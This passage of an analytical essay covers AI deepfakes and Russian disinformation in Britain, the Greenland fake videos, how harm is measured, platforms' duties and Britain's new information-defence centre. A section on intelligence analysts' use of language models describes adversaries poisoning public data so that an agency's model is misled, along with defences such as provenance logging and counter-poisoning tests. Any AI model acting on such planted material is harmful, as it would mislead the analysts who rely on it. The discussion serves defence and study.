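The evidence is better for the first step in Dover's chain, that people have become unsure what to trust. Stockwell reported that some voters in 2024 could not tell whether election material was authentic. In one British case that involved no deepfake, social media users decided that a Reform UK candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blamed persistent exaggeration of the AI threat for creating an atmosphere in which such theories thrive, which is close to Martin's point.

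Deepfakes can also harm democracy without misleading voters. Stockwell described sexual deepfakes of female British politicians, several of whom said the material had distressed them, and warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office.

Polls show widespread unease but give little evidence of its cause. DIGIT reported an earlier survey in which 87.4 per cent of people in Britain were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of respondents in Full Fact's 2026 polling said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as government and parliament. That question covered all political misinformation, not only deepfakes, and people are poor judges of why they distrust something. Full Fact also warned that misleading use of genuine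 information remains more common than outright fabrication, as in Dover's McDonald's example.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* also cites a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are generally good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If so, the greater danger may be that people reject accurate reporting, including about a war. Both fakes and warnings about fakes could cause this, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

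### The Greenland fakes: views, beliefs and decisions

In January 2026, as President Trump pressed for American control of Greenland, pro-Russian accounts spread a series of false news reports, which Thorsson (2026) traced in *Russian disinformation exploits Trump’s Greenland push to weaken NATO*. On 13 January, a video claimed that the investigative group Bellingcat had found Germany's army preparing for an American invasion of the island. Two days later, a clip with BBC branding claimed that Ukraine would secretly send 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers there to confront the Americans. On 17 January, a Danish newsreader appeared to announce that Denmark would take back F-16 fighter jets it had given to Ukraine. The footage was real, but its makers had added a false soundtrack in which the newsreader spoke Dutch instead of Danish.

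Some coverage called the episode the "Fake War for Greenland" and said AI had made the videos. The Cipher Brief (2026) called the Danish clip a deepfake. However, Thorsson described forged branding, professional editing and replaced audio without mentioning AI, so it is unclear how much AI was used.

The audience figure comes from SecAlliance, a London threat intelligence firm, which published a report on the campaign on 10 February. Thorsson gives the firm's estimate as a "total reach" of 3 million across mainstream social platforms in January. Other coverage made the stronger claim that 3.03 million people had viewed the campaign. Reach usually estimates how many people could have seen a set of posts, and a total across several platforms can count the same person more than once. Individual posts had much smaller audiences. The Cipher Brief reported 45,300 views on X for the Danish clip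 and 254,300 for a fake video attributed to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank.

Even an exact count of viewers would not show how many believed the story. A view can mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and some viewers may have been bots or people mocking the Dutch. Someone who believed it might already have opposed aid to Ukraine, in which case the video did not change their position. The video could affect an election only by changing how people voted or whether they voted, and a government only by influencing officials directly or creating public pressure that they acted on.

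Sam Collard, who co-wrote the SecAlliance report, said the campaign was meant to create a broad impression that Western alliances are fragile and support for Ukraine may not last. Its aim may not have been to make people believe the individual stories. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who had not seen SecAlliance's underlying material, took a similar view of Russian operations in general. He told Holm, in *While 30,000 Soldiers Practice War*, that they often try to make people doubt what is true and whom to trust.

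Researchers could test that explanation by comparing confidence in Nato among people who saw the fakes and similar people who did not. The comparison would be difficult because an American president really was demanding an ally's territory, which could damage confidence in Nato without any Russian involvement. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the West had created the crisis entirely by itself, and Holm conceded that she might be right.

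### Estimating the harm in Britain

Full Fact and the University of Westminster tried to judge the harm of AI fakes from their content. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered material that people across Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The two organisations used a harm model from an earlier four-year research project to assess what each piece could lead someone to believe and what might follow.

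| Full Fact and Westminster's judgement | Items | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Created a substantially false or misleading understanding | 94 | 83.9% |
| Had substantial potential to contribute to a specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| Had little or no potential for such harm | 66 | 58.9% |

The possible harms ranged from financial scams and bad health decisions to vigilante violence and long-term changes in political attitudes. The researchers rated the risk of these harms but did not measure how many people changed their behaviour. They described the collection as a snapshot, so the percentages do not apply to all AI misinformation in Britain. More than half of the sample had little or no potential for a specific harm, so a false item is not necessarily a dangerous one.

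CREST examined campaigns from the perspective of the state behind them. It separated effort (what the operators do), exposure (who encounters it) and effect (what changes as a result), and concluded that there is no adequate method for estimating how foreign operations affect Britain. Many reports rely on reach and engagement figures designed for marketing, which CREST considered "likely misleading". At least six government departments and agencies work on the problem with different priorities, so there is no single official view of its scale. The government could therefore be overestimating or underestimating the damage.

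Slow effects are especially hard to detect because years of repeated messages could wear down trust without any single event to investigate, whereas a rumour after an attack may contribute to a riot within days. CREST proposed comparing operations by how much people reproduce their messages, how far they reach, how strongly they resonate, how much resistance they provoke and what happens in the real world. This could help officials decide which campaign to deal with first, but it would not measure how many people's minds a campaign had changed.

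CREST also judged that Russian operators probably believe their campaigns work and so keep investing in them, whatever the true effect. They may believe this partly because, as Hanhijärvi found, operators count Western media attention as success, so alarmed coverage could help keep a campaign funded even if the campaign had persuaded nobody.

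## What intelligence agencies, platforms and governments can do

Dover writes more about intelligence agencies than about platforms or governments. In his book, he proposes rebuilding intelligence around open sources and shrinking the secret state. According to Hurst's summary, this would still give governments the support they need. Open-source information is often cheaper to collect than secrets, and an agency that relies on it can show the public how it reached a conclusion.

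Disinformation complicates the proposal because adversaries plant fakes in the same places. On 19 June 2021, the ship-tracking website MarineTraffic showed two Nato warships leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing to within miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed that neither ship had left port. Helen Innes, Andrew Dawson and Martin Innes of Cardiff University discussed the case in an article for CREST. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, volunteers with antennas pass the signals to the website, and nobody verifies what the volunteers send. Anyone could easily submit false data, which news reports overlooked when they suggested a sophisticated attack on satellite navigation.

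This lie appeared in one open source and was exposed through another, so the danger lies more in trusting a single source than in using open sources. The Cardiff researchers describe an arms race in which analysts and the people trying to fool them keep adapting to each other, so a check that works this year may not work next year.

Outside experts could help with the checking. A specialist in missile debris or regional accents might notice something a generalist would miss. On page 99 of the book, Dover explains why agencies find such people hard to use. If a department invites academics to a workshop, its questions reveal what it doesn't know. He gives the invented example of a meeting about Chinese 5G equipment, which would reveal that the department was worried about network security. Bringing an academic inside the agency avoids this, but the agency has to pay for security vetting and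 the academic has to accept limits on what they can publish. The same obstacles would apply to an agency that wanted help spotting fakes, though Dover doesn't mention fakes on that page.

### Using language models without being fooled

In his January 2026 essay for Centrum Balticum, Dover writes that information science used to involve drawing meaning from scarce data and now has to deal with an abundance of it. Large language models help because they are good at finding patterns and outliers. An agency could use one to spot changes in the terms people use over time or between regions, and newer models can combine text with images, video and audio. Analysts can also question a model and refine an assessment with it, and Dover notes that these exchanges may affect the model's later assessments. That could be useful, but mistakes that analysts miss may also reappear in those assessments.

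Dover's main concern is deliberate manipulation. He says the field has no mature way to avoid being "gamed", and that even the most sophisticated systems are "highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries". He gives no example, but data poisoning is an obvious one. An adversary who expects an agency's model to use data from public websites can fill some of them with false reports. Dover thinks part of the analyst's job is now to find the machine's errors, which will be difficult if relying on the machine has eroded the analyst's skills.

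Dover lists several safeguards without explaining how to carry them out. One is "provenance by design", a phrase he credits to others, which means building a system from the start to record where information came from and what happened to it, much as engineers build in privacy or security. Each phase of an assessment needs a log that someone else can test. Analysts should run "counter-poisoning" stress tests, which presumably means checking whether planted material changes the answer, and compare the result with independent sources. They should also state their confidence in the underlying intelligence, the prompts, the model and its output, and look for evidence that would prove their conclusion wrong.

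Dover also wants agencies to be able to see how a model weighs evidence and how its answers change with different prompts. Seeing how it weighs evidence is much harder. A log can record the model's inputs and outputs, but the model's explanation for relying on one document over another may not match the calculation that produced its answer. Changing the documents or the prompt and comparing the answers is a more dependable test.

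### An invented example: checking a suspect video

Suppose a video on Telegram seems to show Nato soldiers shelling a farmhouse in eastern Estonia. An analyst asks an LLM whether the video is genuine and gets the answer that it probably is, with citations to five news articles.

The analyst first establishes provenance by saving the earliest copy they can find, along with the time and the account that posted it. The log records the exact question, the model version, the articles and the answer, so that a colleague can repeat the work. When the analyst reads the articles, they find that all five rely on the same Telegram post.

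Suppose the analyst started with even odds that the attack had happened, and that a report like this is twice as likely to appear if the attack was real. Five independent reports would double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 per cent. Five copies of one report would double them only once, to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

To test for poisoning, the analyst removes the five articles and asks again. The model's answer is now inconclusive, so its first answer depended on the articles. When the analyst asks for an argument that someone staged the video, the model produces an equally fluent one, which is a reason to have little confidence in its assessment here.

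The analyst then tries to falsify the claim. If shells had hit the farmhouse, the building should be damaged, but a commercial satellite picture from the next day shows it intact. The local police, an independent source, heard no shelling. This evidence rules out the caption's claim but doesn't show that AI made the video. An image search finds the same footage in a 2019 post about a training exercise in another country, so the analyst rejects the deepfake explanation too. In the final report, the analyst expresses high confidence that no attack took place at the farmhouse and that the footage is old, but low confidence about who posted it.

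### Will the models save labour?

People did most of the work in that example, which fits Dover's forecast that LLMs will not save labour in the short to medium term and will need large amounts of human work and careful procedures. He also says they are currently most useful for making analysts more productive. These claims can both be true if agencies use the extra capacity to examine more material instead of employing fewer people.

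Whether AI tools save time on a task depends on how long checking takes and how often the output is usable, as in Musser's calculation for propaganda. Models have improved quickly since Dover's essay appeared, which makes savings more likely. But a propagandist can skip the checking and accept some bad posts, while an agency that skips it may pass a minister a story planted by an adversary. Savings should therefore come sooner in translation and transcription than in deciding whether a source is genuine.

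The 2026 evidence from influence operations is suggestive at best. The Chinese law enforcement operation that OpenAI described reportedly still used hundreds of people alongside its AI systems, but nobody knows how many it would have needed without AI. A fair test of Dover's forecast would compare the hours analysts spend on equally accurate assessments with and without a model. Intelligence agencies have little reason to publish such figures.

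### A model that responds like a Finn

Dover suggests training an LLM on Finnish language, literature, idioms and schooling so that it responds as a Finn might. An agency could use it to forecast how people in Finland would receive a narrative, to look for "Finnish-specific deception weaknesses" or to play a realistic opponent in an exercise. If the model reacted strongly to a false story about, say, conscription, officials could prepare accurate information before anyone spread the story. Dover also hopes the model would give analysts more empathy and so make them less prone to mirroring, which means assuming that other people think as they do.

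An attacker could use the same forecast of a population's weaknesses to deception to choose the most damaging lie, a risk Dover doesn't discuss. The attacker also has an advantage because they can post several versions of a lie and see which one spreads. A democratic government can hardly test falsehoods on its own citizens, so it would have to calibrate the model with surveys and past cases.

Dover acknowledges that a single model could reproduce stereotypes, give too much weight to supposedly essential books, and miss the country's many subcultures. A proper version would need many models for different ages, regions and levels of education, all calibrated against evidence from real people, and he thinks even these would struggle to capture enough nuance. He would use them only to develop hypotheses, alongside intelligence from other sources.

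Russian operators already show interest in small audiences. Martin Innes told British MPs that Cardiff researchers had detected Russian operations apparently experimenting with Welsh and Gaelic (Cardiff University, *We are living with disinformation. We are not going to eradicate it*, 2026). A model of the average Briton would be little help in predicting how a Gaelic-speaking community would respond.

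### Mulligan's case for human sources

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, puts more emphasis on secret intelligence because of AI fakes. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, he argues that their spread makes human sources more valuable. He imagines a country that uses AI to generate ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. An eavesdropper who can't tell them apart has a one in eleven chance of picking a real call. An agent inside the government might know which calls took place but not what was said, which the intercepts would supply.

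He also argues that having commercial satellite images no longer gives an agency an advantage over its rivals, because anyone can order them at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. He compares this with betting on horses. Gamblers who used statistical models in the 1980s made enormous profits, but now every serious gambler has such models and the remaining edge comes from human judgement.

Dover's case for open sources still holds against this argument, because widely available information can be the best way to learn what is happening even if a rival has it too. His proposal to shrink the secret state is harder to defend if the advantage comes from secrets. Mulligan expects a growing role for intelligence officers who work abroad without official cover, which is at odds with Dover's book.

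Mulligan acknowledges that human sources can use AI to lie. An agent could give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of their office and their own past reports, then ask it to invent plausible secrets. Running the model on a private computer would make this less risky for the agent. Fabricators can also now make convincing documents and photographs without an intelligence service's help. One remedy he suggests is AI that analyses faces for signs of lying. He cites a system that was 98 per cent accurate in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it were 98 per cent accurate with both liars and honest people, half of the agents it flagged would be honest if one agent in fifty were lying.

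Dover and Mulligan are closer on human intelligence than Dover's book suggests. In the LLM essay, Dover says models can examine interview transcripts and find falsehoods but do not yet replace handling agents, which he calls a human relationship. Mulligan presents his article as advice on what agencies should do and makes few claims about what they are doing, so it can't show how much human sources help in practice. Those sources also have to be independent, because an agent who repeats a rumour from Telegram gives an analyst no further evidence that it is true.

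### What platforms have to do

In the Gaza article, Dover complains about ranking algorithms and encrypted messaging but proposes no remedy for either. Martin Innes went further and told MPs there was a case for revisiting how accountable platforms are for what they publish, since they make a lot of money from it.

Existing laws deal with parts of the problem. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering certain illegal content, including content that amounts to the offence of foreign interference, and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. But a post is not illegal simply because it is false. The offence also requires a link to a foreign power, which proxies and anonymous accounts are largely used to hide.

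The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing Dover's complaint about ranking. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from their recommendation systems, and lists labelling deepfakes as one possible measure. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that make deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial. Honest companies may comply, but a troll farm has no reason to. The photograph of the burning McDonald's was also real, so a label for AI-made content would not have applied to it.

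Removal can work when a fake is public and someone can refute it with authority. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian officials warned that a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering might appear. According to CREST, one was circulating less than two weeks later. Several platforms removed it under their rules on deceptive synthetic media, and Zelensky quickly debunked it. The video was easier to counter because it was crude, the public was on guard, and Zelensky could deny it himself. None of this applies to a rumour about an unknown soldier in a private WhatsApp group, which platforms cannot see and therefore cannot remove.

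### Britain's new centre

In March 2026 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee recommended that Britain set up a national centre against disinformation, as France and Sweden had done. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the National Centre for Information Defence at the United Nations on 22 September. Its purpose is to "detect, attribute and disrupt information warfare from hostile states", according to UK Parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee welcomes new centre to combat disinformation* (2026). The committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, called earlier governments' approach "disjointed and without organisation".

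These three tasks quite closely match problems that Dover describes. Faster detection would give a fake less time to reach thousands of people. Attribution would make it harder for a state to hide behind contractors and proxies, and disruption would target troll farms and bot networks. Dover noted in 2022 that governments had sometimes declined to investigate interference for diplomatic reasons. A centre does not remove the temptation to do so if ministers control what it publishes.

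The design of the UK's planned center to fight disinformation was still vague when Burnham announced it. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office was understood to be leading the early work, with intelligence agencies, police and social media companies helping to decide how the center would operate. It could combine work now split between several departments. The independent Rycroft Review of foreign influence in British politics also called for a minister and a senior official with clear responsibility for online interference.

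*UK gears up for fight against Russia's disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the centre would target AI-driven fakes as well as Russian disinformation more generally. The centre will need to look beyond national politics. *Disinformation Goes Local* (Jennion) describes Russian campaigns that use AI to imitate local news and exploit regional grievances. Before the 2026 French local elections, analysts identified up to 140 imitation news sites, about 20 of which posed as local outlets. Officials in London may not recognise a false story about a council in Wales as quickly as people who live there.

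A centre like this also needs public trust. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, Nina Jankowicz (2026) asks whether it can survive accusations of censorship. She led a disinformation board at the US Department of Homeland Security in 2022, which collapsed after such accusations, and she calls that attempt a miserable failure. Dover also warns in his book that a state can turn surveillance tools on political movements at home. Since foreign operators often amplify what citizens already say, a centre that tracks foreign campaigns will come across a lot of lawful domestic speech. Publishing the evidence behind its attributions would let outsiders check how it separates the two.

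### Living with disinformation

The Foreign Affairs Committee wants Britain and its allies to make their information ecosystems "an impenetrable and unattractive target" for Russia. Making them unattractive is more realistic than making them impenetrable. Martin Innes, who gave evidence to the inquiry, doubts that anyone can eradicate disinformation. He said the best data showed that more than 70 countries had been targets between 2011 and 2023. He also described how accounts in the Doppelganger network joined the speculation about the Princess of Wales's health in the days before she announced that she had cancer. They used the story, one of the biggest on social media, to draw attention to posts attacking Ukraine. A government could identify those accounts, but it could not have stopped the public from speculating about the princess.

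Sanctions are meant to deter such work. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia’s Information War Against the West* (2026) reports that Britain had sanctioned 106 people and organisations for their roles in Russian information warfare between October 2024 and July 2026. Cardiff University quotes Innes as saying the effect of sanctions is poorly understood. Some of the organisations his team studied took pride in being sanctioned, received awards in Russia and won more contracts. If contractors are competing for the Kremlin's money, as Hanhijärvi's research suggests, a British sanction can serve as a recommendation. Sanctions may still make it harder for firms to pay for Western services, so the government would need to track both effects.

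### The MI6 chief's speech

At the Doha Forum in Qatar, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, named conflict, technology and the erosion of trust as three connected forces (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, 2026). "Technology makes deception cheap", she said, and she included cognitive warfare among the threats that had come closer to home. She also said that hostile acts below the threshold of war have no established norms, which makes it hard to know when and how to respond, a difficulty Dover had described in 2022. She proposed quiet diplomacy and patient rebuilding of trust as part of the answer. These might lower the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but they would not help an analyst identify a fake.

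Her warning about AI went beyond disinformation. The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reported that she saw an urgent need for mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from surging beyond human control. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine, she also expected AI to allow personalised manipulation on a larger scale.

On 1 December an anonymous post in Japanese gave a purported transcript of a call in which Burnham and President Macron of France agreed that they wanted the war in Ukraine to continue. Russian state media amplified it, and on 3 December Moscow announced that it was summoning the British and French ambassadors. Britain and France issued a joint denial the next day, and Metreweli told the forum that the story was false.

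Nobody has shown that AI wrote the transcript, and a person could have written it. The story reached governments within three days, as Dover feared propaganda might, but it is not clear that the fake deceived any of them. Russia's foreign ministry may have summoned the ambassadors because it believed the transcript or because the story was useful.
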